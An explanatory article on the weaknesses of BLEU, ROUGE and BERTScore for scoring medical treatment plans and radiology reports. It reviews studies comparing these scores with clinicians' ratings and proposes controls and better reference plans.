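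Opposites are harder because language models learn vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in similar contexts. A patient can "stop" or "start" apixaban, "before" or "after" surgery. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a translation that had a BERTScore of 0.85 with "anger" in place of "happiness" and every other word correct. Negation causes similar trouble. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier experiments in which scores based on BERT stayed high for negated sentences. The tests on real reports below don't support a tutorial by Vitalab, a research group, which says that BERTScore heavily penalises a report of "a small pleural effusion" when the reference has none. The similarities in the tutorial's example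 also look like illustrative round numbers.

BERTScore detects changes in word order better than the older measures do. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 667 pairs of sentences from a collection built by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L all reached about 0.53, and BERTScore 0.69.

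Both measures have versions that weight words differently. BERTScore's optional weighting makes rare words count for more, so omitting "anaphylaxis" would lower the score more than omitting "surgery". But "not" is one of the most common words in any set of treatment plans, so it would get less weight, and deleting it, the most dangerous single-word deletion, would lower the score even less.

| Problem | METEOR | BERTScore |
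|---|---|---|
| Every word counts alike | Later versions weight some words more | Optional weighting by rarity, which lowers the weight of "not" |
| Reversals change one word | No help | Little help, since opposites have similar vectors |
| Correct rewording doesn't match | Helps if the dictionary has the synonym | Helps most here, if the model has learned the term |
| Steps can change places | Almost no help in a long text | Some help |
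| The patient is not in the calculation | No help | No help |

### Tests on rewritten medical reports

The most detailed test of these measures on medical text concerns chest X-ray reports. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 70 real reports, changing one of 12 aspects at a time, such as location, severity, size or negation. Clinicians reviewed all 400 resulting pairs. Half contain a clinically significant error, such as a 3 cm mass that becomes an 8 cm one, or "no evidence of pneumothorax" that becomes "pneumothorax is present". The other half contain a change that wouldn't affect care, such as "mass" becoming "lesion".

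A useful measure would score the harmless changes higher than the harmful ones. All four general measures did the reverse. The table gives average scores on a 0–100 scale for all 400 pairs and for the 20 that concern negation.

| Measure | Harmful, all | Harmless, all | Harmful, negation | Harmless, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | 83.0 | 24.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 | 88.7 | 46.6 |
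| METEOR | 89.4 | 70.2 | 90.6 | 49.2 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 88.9 |

Part of this gap comes from how the team built the pairs. In the harmful pairs, they kept much of the surrounding report so that the error would be the main difference. In the harmless pairs, they often cut the surrounding text so that measures couldn't score well just because the reports looked alike. The harmful pairs therefore share more text, and the table doesn't show how often a harmful report would outscore a harmless one in practice. The high scores for harmful changes are firmer evidence. All four measures stay high when a text contains one wrong fact but otherwise matches, as in candidate C.

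*ReEvalMed* also includes a smaller test with five levels of error, from changes of style to outright contradictions, and four reports at each level. Scores should fall with each level. But on every measure, reports with a single clinically significant error scored higher than reports with minor, harmless inaccuracies. The team explains that the harmless inaccuracies changed more of the text. Reports that contradicted themselves also scored higher than reports with several serious errors, because one added sentence is enough to create a contradiction.

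In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) reused the 400 pairs to test whether any cut-off could separate harmful from harmless changes. At the best-balanced cut-off, BLEU classified 19% of each kind correctly and BERTScore 24%. Guessing would give 50%, but these figures are partly low because the harmful pairs share more text, so it is fairer to compare the measures with each other than with chance. A version of BERTScore that used a radiology-trained model reached only 26.5%, so exposure to medical vocabulary made little difference.

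In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of trimmed text by editing whole reports of lower-spine MRI scans. Reversing a negation lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, the same as a harmless paraphrase, and naming the wrong level of the spine lowered it by 5.3%. Superficial changes, such as adding a standard header or repeating sentences, lowered it by 11.5%. Some of the labels are debatable. The team counted changing "disc bulge" to "disc protrusion" as harmless, although radiologists distinguish the two, and changing "stenosis" to "narrowing" as a significant error. The results for negation and spinal level don't depend on those labels.

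Small drops in BERTScore need careful interpretation because raw scores fall within a narrow range. MAIRA-2, one of the models that Palau and colleagues tested, was developed for chest X-rays. Its sample report on a spine MRI begins by describing clear lungs, yet its average BERTScore on one set of scans was 89.7 out of 100, against 91.6 for the best model. So the 0.02 drop that Sharma and colleagues report after introducing multiple errors into CT reports is larger than it looks. Zhang and colleagues recommend rescaling scores so that random pairs of sentences get about zero. If random pairs averaged 0.85, a raw drop of 0.02 would become 0.13. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read, but it doesn't change which of two reports scores higher, so a reversed negation would still lower the score as much as a paraphrase.

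Some newer measures do much better on the *ReEvalMed* pairs. Lu and colleagues asked language models to list the differences between the two reports and judge whether each one mattered. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly classified 91.5% of the harmful changes and 84% of the harmless ones, and recognised reversals and synonyms far more reliably than any similarity score. But it too received only the reference and the candidate, so given the 12-word reference that omits the allergy, it would be unable to detect that cefazolin is dangerous for this patient.

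## Choosing the reference plan

The reference plan is usually a note that one clinician wrote in the patient's record for colleagues at the same hospital, who know the abbreviations and can ask about anything missing. A generated plan scored against this note gains points for making the same decision, but also for using the same abbreviations, being about the same length and leaving out the same information.

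Some of the reference text may come from earlier visits. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) cites a literature review in which 66 to 90% of clinicians used copy and paste. They copy earlier notes partly to save time and partly so that each note contains enough evidence for billing. A model that reproduces the copied text scores higher, even if the text no longer matters to the patient's care.

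### Where MedPlan's score came from

In *MEDPLAN*, Hsu, Dao and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes the plan section of outpatient and emergency notes. These are general medical plans, not surgical ones, and all the notes are from one hospital in Taiwan in 2021. The reference for each test patient was the plan from the latest visit. The model received the symptoms and findings from that visit and, depending on the version, up to 20 of the patient's earlier notes and 10 notes from similar patients. The team also fine-tuned three small models on the hospital's notes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the patient's earlier notes but no similar cases, and did not fine-tune them.

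The table shows the two OpenAI models and the best small model, Medical-Mixtral-7B. In the last row, the model writes a diagnosis-like assessment before the plan.

| Model | Earlier notes | Tuning | Similar cases | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | No | No | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | No | 0.029 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral | No | Yes | No | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| Mixtral | Yes | No | No | 0.170 | 0.365 |
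| Mixtral | Yes | Yes | No | 0.298 | 0.542 |
| Mixtral | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.312 | 0.570 |
| Mixtral, assessment first | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.318 | 0.582 |

Adding the patient's earlier notes made the largest difference, raising the tuned model's BLEU by 0.231. Tuning a model that already had the notes raised BLEU by 0.128, adding similar cases by 0.014, and writing the assessment first by 0.006. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved notes helped by adding to the model's knowledge, which may be partly right, since a good plan depends on the patient's history. But the earlier notes also contain the earlier plans, so a model could score well by repeating the last one. The comparison doesn't include copying the last plan, so we can't tell how much of the 0.318 BLEU score copying alone would achieve.

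The gap between MedPlan and GPT-4o is even harder to interpret, because the two had different inputs and only MedPlan was fine-tuned on the hospital's notes. In a fairer comparison, where the untuned Mixtral model had the same earlier notes as GPT-4o, Mixtral still scored about six times as high (0.170 against 0.029). A small model is very unlikely to plan treatment six times as well as GPT-4o, so the form of the answers probably explains much of the difference.

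Length alone could have a large effect on the scores. Suppose a model copies the 20-word reference for the gallbladder patient exactly, then adds 180 words of accurate explanation. ROUGE-1 recall is 1, but precision is 20/200, so F1 is 0.18. BLEU-4 is 0.09. Both metrics clip matches, so repeating the reference's words in the explanation wouldn't raise either score. GPT-4o's ROUGE-1 of 0.154 is therefore not far from what a perfect plan with a long explanation would get, though a bad plan might get the same score.

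The paper's sample case suggests that the hospital's plans are short. For a patient with several risk factors for heart disease, MedPlan generated, "Cardiac catheterization. If symptoms persist, keep Kerlone, Cozaar, and encourage exercise and diet control." The baseline model generated only "Keep current Rx", meaning continue the current prescriptions. Hsu and colleagues present MedPlan's answer as clearly better. However, the note for that visit records no chest pain, so the model may have carried over "if symptoms persist" from an earlier plan.

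A physician review could have settled which plans were better, but the paper describes it in only one sentence in an appendix. Physicians at the hospital reviewed a subset of the outputs, and MedPlan showed "approximately 66% improvement in clinical assessments" over the baseline. The paper doesn't report the number of physicians, the number of cases or the scale, so it's unclear what improved by 66%. The baseline in that passage is the small model, so the review provides no evidence about GPT-4o or o1.

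Dou, Zhang and colleagues had already noticed the effect of length on ROUGE in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* (2024), which tested small, now outdated Chinese-language models. On one set of online consultations, the models' replies were on average two to nine times as long as the doctors'. The model with the shortest replies had the highest ROUGE-L, 17.4 on a 0–100 scale. After the team trained it to follow a doctor's diagnostic steps, its replies became three times as long and its ROUGE-L fell to 10.3. In a separate test with simulated patients, the same training raised its rate of correct diagnoses from 34% to 54%.

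### Tuning on a clinic's shorthand

Tuning produced an even larger jump in radiation oncology. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Open-Source Large Language Models to Improve Their Performance*, tuned two small models on short diagnoses from one department to predict the radiotherapy each patient received. On 403 cases kept out of the training, the LLaMA2 model's best ROUGE-1 rose from 0.075 to 0.531. The n = 10 reported beside the significance test counts temperature settings, which control how random the output is, not patients. The test therefore shows that the gain holds across settings, but does not measure how much it varies between patients.

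In the paper's example, the physician prescribed "25 Gy/ 5 fx photons" for an early breast cancer, meaning 25 gray in five sessions. The untuned model wrote a long general explanation and suggested 40 to 50 gray in 10 to 14 sessions, so some of its low score probably reflects a real difference in content. The tuned model gave the right dose in the department's format but added "with adjuvant chemo", which appears in neither the printed diagnosis nor the physician's plan. If we split the text at punctuation, 11 of the reference's 12 words and numbers occur in the tuned answer, which gives a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.92. Removing the phrase about chemotherapy would not change that recall. The paper's formula for ROUGE-1 is a recall, although the accompanying text calls it a precision.

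Two trainee radiation oncologists graded the tuned models' regimens and found 64% of LLaMA2's and 66% of the other model's acceptable. They considered the rest potentially unsafe or worse. They didn't grade the untuned models' output because it was too messy, so there are no clinical grades to show whether the sevenfold rise in ROUGE-1 came with better regimens. The grading scale measured how far a regimen deviated from the physician's plan, which was the reference, so an equally good alternative could get a lower grade.

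Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several treatments may be acceptable for the same patient, and that the choice can depend on the doctor's prescribing habits, the hospital's resources and the patient's insurance. A model can't infer any of these from a diagnosis. The team excluded patients who had an alternative primary plan on file, which gave each case a single answer but removed some of the cases in which clinicians had considered more than one plan.

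### When a model drafts the reference

Having a language model draft the references saves clinicians time, but it can favour that model. In *RTPhy‐ChatBot*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four systems on 20 questions about radiotherapy physics. To make the reference answers, they gave all four systems' answers to Gemini-2.0-Flash, one of the four, and asked it to combine them. Senior physicists then corrected errors but kept most of Gemini's structure and phrasing. Three physicists separately rated the four systems' original answers on a five-point scale, without knowing which system had written each answer.

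| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Physicists' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.61 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Moonshot-v1 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 3.8 |
| RTPhy-ChatBot | 0.51 | 0.21 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.17 | 4.0 |

Gemini led clearly on both ROUGE scores, but the physicists rated it about level with the others. Wei and colleagues say this may be partly because Gemini helped write the references. Drafting the references doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since GPT-4o drafted the reference reports for the surgical wound benchmark and had the lowest BLEU-1 there. An evaluator can avoid this possible bias by drafting the references with a model that isn't being tested or, better, by asking surgeons to write them before seeing any model output.

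### A surgeon's text can be the weaker one

Using a surgeon's text as the reference assumes that it is at least as good as the candidate. In *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction*, Pandey, Jawade and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly for patients having lung cancer surgery. Surgeons read summaries of 200 patients, predicted who would have complications and gave brief reasons. Three language models wrote remarks on the same patients' risks. These remarks explain risks rather than recommend treatment, so they are only indirect evidence about plans.

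A panel of thoracic surgeons rated a model's remark "better" if it was clearer or more clinically informative than the surgeon's, and "worse" if it missed a critical risk factor, made an implausible inference, overestimated the risk or was too wordy. The paper reports that many of the models' remarks matched or exceeded the surgeons' in clarity, while some surgeons' remarks remained superior. It doesn't report how many remarks fell into each category, so we can't tell how often the surgeon's text was the weaker one.

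The published examples also show that a remark could count as "better" and still contain errors. One such remark, written by a model, described a patient with a body mass index of 36 as having a low one. The surgeons made mistakes too. One described a patient's lung function as normal and then as poor, and called the planned removal of a lobe "only a wedge procedure", which is a smaller operation. If that surgeon's remark were the reference, a model would lose points for describing the patient correctly.

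The surgeons' predictions were also a poor standard for risk. The surgeons predicted complications for 45% of the patients who went on to have them and for about 20% of those who didn't. A simple statistical model with the same false positive rate identified 74% of the patients who had complications. The surgeons saw only written clinical data, not the patients, so they might do better in practice.

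Clinicians find faults in ordinary notes as well. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners checked notes of 57 mock consultations without being told that doctors had written some of them. They found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per doctor-written note. Oncologists have also given colleagues' plans low marks for completeness, as the next section describes. But reviewers can be wrong too. A senior clinician rechecked two of the doctors' notes and found that the supposed errors in one were reasonable inferences by the doctor who had seen the patient.

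### Preparing the references

A second surgeon should therefore check each reference against the whole patient record and discuss any correction with the author where possible. They should do this before anyone generates a candidate, so that a model's wording can't influence the reference.

*Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) measured how a more careful reference affects automatic scoring. A clinician listened to a recording of each consultation and listed every fact discussed, marking it as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. The team then scored 20 generated notes against these checklists and against the original doctors' notes. ROUGE-L's rank correlation with clinicians' judgements was 0.64 with the checklists and 0.43 with the notes. Some of this improvement arises because the clinicians used the same checklists when judging the generated notes. The notes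 also covered only the history and examination, not treatment. A checklist took about an hour for a ten-minute consultation, so an evaluator with limited time may do better to review fewer cases thoroughly.

The reviewer should also record acceptable alternatives, such as "omit three doses" for the gallbladder patient. An overlap score can't use a note in the margin, so each alternative has to appear in a complete reference plan. Where surgeons disagree, several of them should write their own. Suppose a second surgeon writes this for the gallbladder patient:

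> elective lap chole under ga avoid cefazolin prior anaphylaxis omit three doses of apixaban preoperatively

If we score each candidate against both references and keep the higher score, the ROUGE-1 F1 of candidate B, a safe plan, rises from 0.24 to 0.69. But the unsafe plan that orders cefazolin still gets 0.82 and the one that starts apixaban still gets 0.95, because adding references doesn't stop an unsafe plan from matching the original reference.

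Using several references can also create a new problem with BLEU, because it counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them. Suppose one reference contains "use general anaesthesia and omit three doses of apixaban" and another "use spinal anaesthesia and omit five doses of apixaban". Both follow the UK guidance. The candidate "use spinal anaesthesia and omit three doses of apixaban" is unsafe, because three doses are too few before a spinal. Its BLEU-4 is still 1, the maximum, because every sequence of one to four words in it occurs in at least one reference. ROUGE-1 compares it with each reference separately and gives 0.89. When decisions depend on each other, evaluators should also calculate BLEU against each reference separately.

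Finally, each reference plan needs a date and the edition of the guideline that the reviewer checked it against. An old plan may have been correct when the surgeon wrote it, but a model that follows newer guidance would lose points for departing from it. The radiation oncology data probably include such plans, because 726 of the 7,903 cases had diagnosis codes from ICD-9, which US hospitals stopped using in October 2015. Wang and colleagues removed these cases from the code-prediction task but kept them for treatment regimens. If a guideline has changed, the reviewer should update the plan or exclude the case.

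### Two controls

Besides the baseline that uses the same sentence for every patient, two other sets of scores help an evaluator interpret a model's result, and neither requires another model.

For the first control, the evaluator submits each patient's previous plan, unchanged, as if it were the model's output. Soni and Demner-Fushman did this with assessments and plans from intensive care in *Toward Relieving Clinician Burden by Automatically Generating Progress Notes* (2024). They had 7,089 pairs of consecutive notes, and the task was to write the second from the first and the data collected in between. The copied first note scored 50.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while their main model, BioMistral, scored 18.9. The copy also scored higher on BERTScore (89.1 to 80.5) and on a measure that compares medical concepts (55.5 to 19.6).

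By definition, the copied note contained nothing new about the patient. In a manual check of 30 cases, BioMistral added relevant new information in 12, and a larger model, Mixtral, did so in 22. All the models also included some content unrelated to the patient, so their notes weren't necessarily better overall. But the copied note scored far higher than the models' notes, which sometimes included the right updates, even though a clinician reads a new note mainly to learn what has changed.

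Many surgical patients have no previous plan. For them, the evaluator can score the referral letter, or another part of the record that the model received, as if it were the model's plan. In *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a test of notes generated from doctor-patient conversations, the transcript scored a ROUGE-L of 40.5 when submitted as the note, while one of the tuned models scored 29.3.

The second control is a plan by another surgeon, who works from the same record as the model and hasn't seen the reference. The second surgeon's plan for the gallbladder patient gets all three critical items right, but its ROUGE-1 F1 against the original reference is only 0.29. A model that scored 0.29 could therefore be as good as this surgeon, and one that scored 0.60 would not necessarily be better. Evaluators who can't get a second plan for every patient can get one for a random sample of patients, then compare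 the model and the surgeon on that sample only. If they have already used the second surgeon's plan as a reference, they need a third surgeon for the control.

| Control | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Previous plan | Scores as high as the model, or higher | The score doesn't show that the model did more than copy. Clinicians should check the decisions that changed between the two plans. |
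| Previous plan | Scores well below the model | Copying the last plan can't explain the model's score, but learning the hospital's style still could. |
| Second surgeon's plan | Scores below the model | The model is closer to the first surgeon's wording or choices than a colleague is. This doesn't make its plans better than the colleague's. |
| Second surgeon's plan | Scores well above the model | The model departs from the reference more than a surgeon does. Clinicians need to find out whether it differs in its decisions or only in length and style. |

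If the second surgeon's plan scores low, someone should compare it with the first surgeon's plan. If the plans differ only in wording, the references need more alternative wordings. If the surgeons chose different treatments, one reference is not enough for that patient, and a panel should review both plans before anyone uses them to score a model.

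## Testing whether the scores agree with clinicians

The examples so far show that BLEU and ROUGE can rank plans wrongly. To find out how often this happens, evaluators ask clinicians to rate a set of plans without seeing the scores, then compare the ratings with the scores. The results are easy to misread because "agrees with clinicians" can mean two different things.

Scores can agree with clinicians' ratings across systems or within patients. To test agreement across systems, the evaluator averages each model's scores and ratings over all patients and checks whether both averages put the models in the same order. Someone choosing between models needs this kind of agreement. To test agreement within patients, the evaluator takes several plans for one patient and checks whether safer plans have higher scores. Anyone using a score to choose a plan or flag a dangerous one needs agreement within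 patients.

### How one can be perfect and the other absent

Suppose three models each write plans for the same four patients. Each cell in this invented table gives the plan's ROUGE-L score, followed by a surgeon's safety rating from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Patient | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 / 1 | 0.30 / 3 | 0.44 / 5 |
| 2 | 0.18 / 2 | 0.27 / 1 | 0.39 / 4 |
| 3 | 0.24 / 4 | 0.33 / 5 | 0.41 / 3 |
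| 4 | 0.17 / 4 | 0.26 / 3 | 0.40 / 2 |
| Average | 0.20 / 2.75 | 0.29 / 3.00 | 0.41 / 3.50 |

The average ROUGE-L scores and the clinicians' average ratings both rank Z first, then Y, then X. But each patient has three pairs of plans, and the safer plan has the higher ROUGE-L in only six of the 12 pairs, which is no better than chance. Z's plan has the highest ROUGE-L for every patient, although it is the safest plan for patients 1 and 2 and the least safe for patients 3 and 4. This could happen if Z's developers had tuned it on the hospital's own notes. ROUGE-L would then indicate which model wrote a plan but not whether the plan was safe.

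Researchers usually report agreement as a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Kendall's tau, for example, counts concordant and discordant pairs of plans. A pair is concordant if the plan with the higher score also has the higher clinician rating, and discordant if that plan has the lower rating.

> tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when half the pairs agree. For patient 2, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 0.33. The values for the four patients are 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1, and their average is 0. Tau for the three models' averages is 1.

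Spearman's rho uses the ranks themselves. If d is the difference between a plan's two ranks and n is the number of plans, then without ties:

> rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For patient 2, the plans rank 1, 2, 3 by score and 2, 1, 3 by rating, so rho is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Rho is often larger than tau on the same data, so one study's rho isn't comparable with another's tau. Tau is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau) ÷ 2, so a tau of 0.2 means 60%. Clinicians often give two plans the same mark, and a version called tau-b adjusts for these ties. If clinicians count errors instead of giving marks, a good score should correlate negatively with the count.

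Many studies pool all the plans and calculate a single correlation. For the 12 plans above, the pooled tau-b is 0.21, although the agreement within patients is zero. Of the 66 pairs, 54 compare plans for different patients, and the overall differences between the models are enough to make the pooled correlation positive. Pooling can also hide real agreement if some patients are harder to plan for than others.

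### Inserting one error

Li and colleagues argue in *ReEvalMed* that a high correlation with radiologists' error counts does not by itself validate a metric. A paired test is a more direct check. The evaluator takes a correct plan, makes one copy with a clinical error and another with only harmless rewording, and scores both against the same reference. The error should lower the score more than the rewording does. Because the rest of the text stays the same, differences in patient or model style can't explain the result. ROUGE-1 fails this test for the gallbladder patient, because candidate C's reversed instruction lowers the score far less than candidate B's safe rewording.

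A test should also compare how much the score drops for different kinds of error. Gupta and colleagues inserted 11 kinds of defect into clinical notes. The largest average drop in ROUGE-1, 0.030, came from rewriting the patient's main complaint as a wordy narrative, which is a fault of style. A made-up normal examination finding, which could hide a disease, lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.016.

Evaluators should insert single errors as well as several at once. When Sharma and colleagues added increasing numbers of errors to CT reports, the metrics behaved similarly at the lowest error level and diverged only when there were many errors. GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to find mistakes, fell by 0.08 at the lowest level and 0.61 at the highest. A surgical plan with one fatal mistake is more like the reports at the lowest level.

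The test also needs unaltered texts, because a measure that flags every text would detect every inserted error. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to check notes for content in the wrong section. It found the misplaced sentence in all 126 altered notes, but it also flagged 28 of the 40 originals. Inserted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. The team's more specific checks found 109 of the 126 misplaced sentences, but only 13% of the misplaced content that clinicians had marked in real notes. Failing a paired test is therefore stronger evidence against a measure than passing one is in its favor.

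### GatorOnco and five oncologists

Among studies with both overlap scores and blinded ratings, *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to surgical planning. The team adapted Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, using clinical notes from the University of Florida's hospitals. The resulting system, GatorOnco, searches cancer guidelines while it writes a plan.

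The test set had 79 patients. To make the reference plans, oncologists took the plan from each patient's first oncology visit and corrected it if it was incomplete or clearly wrong. The team then mixed these 79 plans with 79 from GatorOnco and 79 from the original Llama model. Five oncologists rated all 237 plans on five-point scales without knowing who or what had written them.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | GatorOnco | Oncologists' plans |
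|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.283 | 0.364 | used as reference |
| ROUGE-L | 0.188 | 0.355 | used as reference |
| BERTScore | 0.839 | 0.895 | used as reference |
| Safety | 2.72 | 4.22 | 4.22 |
| Readability | 4.22 | 4.46 | 4.19 |
| Completeness | 3.77 | 3.91 | 3.52 |

The overlap scores and the oncologists' ratings put the two models in the same order. The oncologists rated GatorOnco 1.5 points higher on safety, and also significantly higher on correctness and currency (agreement with up-to-date guidelines). Its ratings were about the same as those for the oncologists' plans on both correctness (4.09 against 4.11) and currency (4.04 against 3.98). However, two models form only one pair, and a random score would put that pair in the right order half the time.

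Completeness ratings match the scores less well. ROUGE was designed to measure how much of a reference a text covers, so it should track this rating best. ROUGE-L nearly doubled from Llama to GatorOnco, yet completeness rose by only 0.14, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.079), though there may still be a small true difference. The mismatch is clearer for the oncologists' plans, which had the lowest completeness rating of the three even though they were the references and would have a perfect ROUGE-L by definition. Disagreement between raters is an unlikely explanation, because they agreed more on completeness than on anything else. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.85 for completeness and 0.65 for safety.

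A plan can also read well and be unsafe. The raters found Llama's plans about as readable as the oncologists' but much less safe.

The team scored two other models without having oncologists rate their plans. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, is almost nine times the size of GatorOnco and had a ROUGE-L of 0.346, only 0.009 below GatorOnco's. In a separate task, the team asked each model to list every type of treatment worth considering for a patient. GatorOnco's list was exactly right for 73 of the 79 patients, compared with between 55 and 68 for the other three models. Llama's list was therefore exactly right for at least five fewer patients than GatorOnco's, although their ROUGE-L scores were almost the same. When training GatorOnco, the team had already replaced word overlap with a reward that compares types of treatment and drug names.

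The study has several limits as a guide to surgical evaluation. Surgery was only one of five treatment types, alongside radiotherapy, chemotherapy, targeted drugs and palliative care, and oncologists wrote and rated the plans. All the patients came from one hospital system, and GatorOnco had trained on that system's notes, so some of its gain in ROUGE-L may come from matching their writing style. Two of the five raters had also helped to review and annotate the cases, and could have recognised some of the reference plans. The paper doesn't report the n-gram length used for BLEU. BLEU-4 is normally well below ROUGE-L, but BLEU is higher here, so these figures may be BLEU-1.

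The biggest gap is that the paper reports no correlation between scores and clinicians' ratings for individual plans. Lyu and colleagues write that automatic metrics largely fail to reflect clinicians' views, but they don't test this within patients, although each of the 79 patients has two generated plans with both scores and ratings. If there were no ties, the plan rated safer would need the higher ROUGE-L score in at least 49 of the 79 patients for the agreement to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

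### Two studies from 2024

An earlier comparison between a model and physicians had the opposite result. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2, a now long-outdated model, to write the notes that emergency physicians send to the ward when they admit a patient. Three emergency physicians rated the model's note and the physician's original note for 50 patients.

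| Measure | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| Usefulness (1–5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Safety (1–5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The model's notes scored more than three times as high on ROUGE-2 as the physicians' notes, but the raters found the model's notes less useful and less safe. In 13 of 150 ratings of the model's notes, and in no ratings of the physicians' notes, they judged that missing information could cause a serious, though not life-threatening, safety event.

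The choice of reference explains much of the reversal. The hospital's handoff notes varied in quality, so the team spent 200 hours rewriting them into a cleaner set. It trained the model on 1,500 of the rewritten notes and used others as references. The references were therefore in a style that the model had learned but the physicians had never seen. Hartman and colleagues add that physicians write concisely and use jargon, which lowers their scores. The three raters had helped prepare the rewritten notes, but still preferred the originals. The paper treats notes as close to the reference if they score above 0.4 on ROUGE-1, 0.2 on ROUGE-2 and 0.3 on ROUGE-L. The physicians' notes missed all three thresholds.

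Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, had ChatGPT-3.5 list the likely diagnoses for patients in 186 hospital progress notes. Physicians and other medical professionals then judged whether each diagnosis was plausible and specific, and whether the list left any out. The team compared these judgements of individual texts with scores from ten automatic metrics. ROUGE-L was the only overlap score among them, so the study has no result for BLEU.

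ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.113 with the overall human score. The best metric, which compares medical concepts using a model called SapBERT, reached 0.185, but none of the ten was significantly better than ROUGE-L. Three metrics trained to predict human ratings had negative correlations, so better diagnoses tended to get slightly lower scores. The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.109 to 0.118 for ROUGE-L's Spearman correlation, which is far too narrow for 186 texts. The interval for its ordinary (Pearson) correlation, −0.03 to 0.26, is more believable and includes zero.

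These results can't show whether ROUGE-L would give the better of two answers for the same patient a higher score, because a single model gave one answer per patient. The low correlation may partly reflect differences between the patients.

### Radiology reports, one at a time

Radiologists have produced most of the evidence on individual texts, usually by counting the errors in generated reports. Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues (2025) compared BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and BERTScore with the error counts of two radiologists on their team in *Automatic Radiology Report Generation*. Higher scores tended to go with fewer errors, but reports with few errors had widely varying scores. The team describes the correlation as "not very high" and gives no tau values in the text.

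The sample was small, and most of the reports in it were good. Each radiologist found no errors in 29 of the 47 reports, so at least 406 of the 1,081 possible pairs were tied. An evaluator testing a score on surgical plans should include enough unsafe plans, even if this means adding some from a weaker model.

*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample and calculated the correlation both ways. Radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in three generated versions of each of 208 chest X-ray reports. Across all 624 versions pooled together, BLEU had a tau-b of 0.034 with the number of errors, which is no agreement. Within cases, the tau-b was −0.153 (95% confidence interval −0.273 to −0.029), meaning that higher BLEU scores tended to go with fewer errors. Pooling hid this real but weak agreement, the opposite of what happened in the invented table.

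Ignoring ties, −0.153 means that the version with fewer errors had the higher BLEU in about 58% of pairs. GREEN, the best metric overall, reached about 60%. BLEU's result also covers only 89 of the 208 cases, compared with 188 for BERTScore, probably because all three versions had the same BLEU, often zero, in many of the cases left out. If so, BLEU couldn't rank the versions in more than half the cases.

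How well the metrics agreed with the radiologists depended greatly on the kind of error. For omitted findings, the best metrics had correlations of about −0.5, but these were specialised metrics that extract a list of diseases from each report. For false findings, wrong locations and wrong severity, even the best metrics showed no significant agreement with the radiologists. ROUGE's tau-b for severity was 0.007. A surgical plan's worst mistakes, such as the wrong side or the wrong dose, are more like these three kinds of error than like omissions.

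The strongest support for overlap scores comes from a study of dental scan reports. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared reports by their model, CBCTRepD, with reports by novice, intermediate and senior radiologists. BLEU and ROUGE-L had Spearman correlations of −0.45 to −0.48 with both the number of omissions and clinicians' marks for medical safety, where lower marks are better. Their correlations with the number of incorrect statements were −0.32 to −0.36. Wu and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful for estimating completeness and preference when there are too many reports to read.

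These correlations are respectable, but the reports came from writers of very different skill. BLEU-4 was 0.07 for the novices and 0.36 for the senior radiologists, so some of the correlation probably reflects who wrote the report, as in the invented table. When the writers were closer in skill, BLEU-4 could rank them in the wrong order. The model's reports had a higher BLEU-4 than the intermediate radiologists' (0.30 against 0.23), but expert radiologists rated them worse for clinical use (2.91 against 2.42, where lower is better). Wu and colleagues suggest that standard phrases raised the model's scores without making its findings more accurate.

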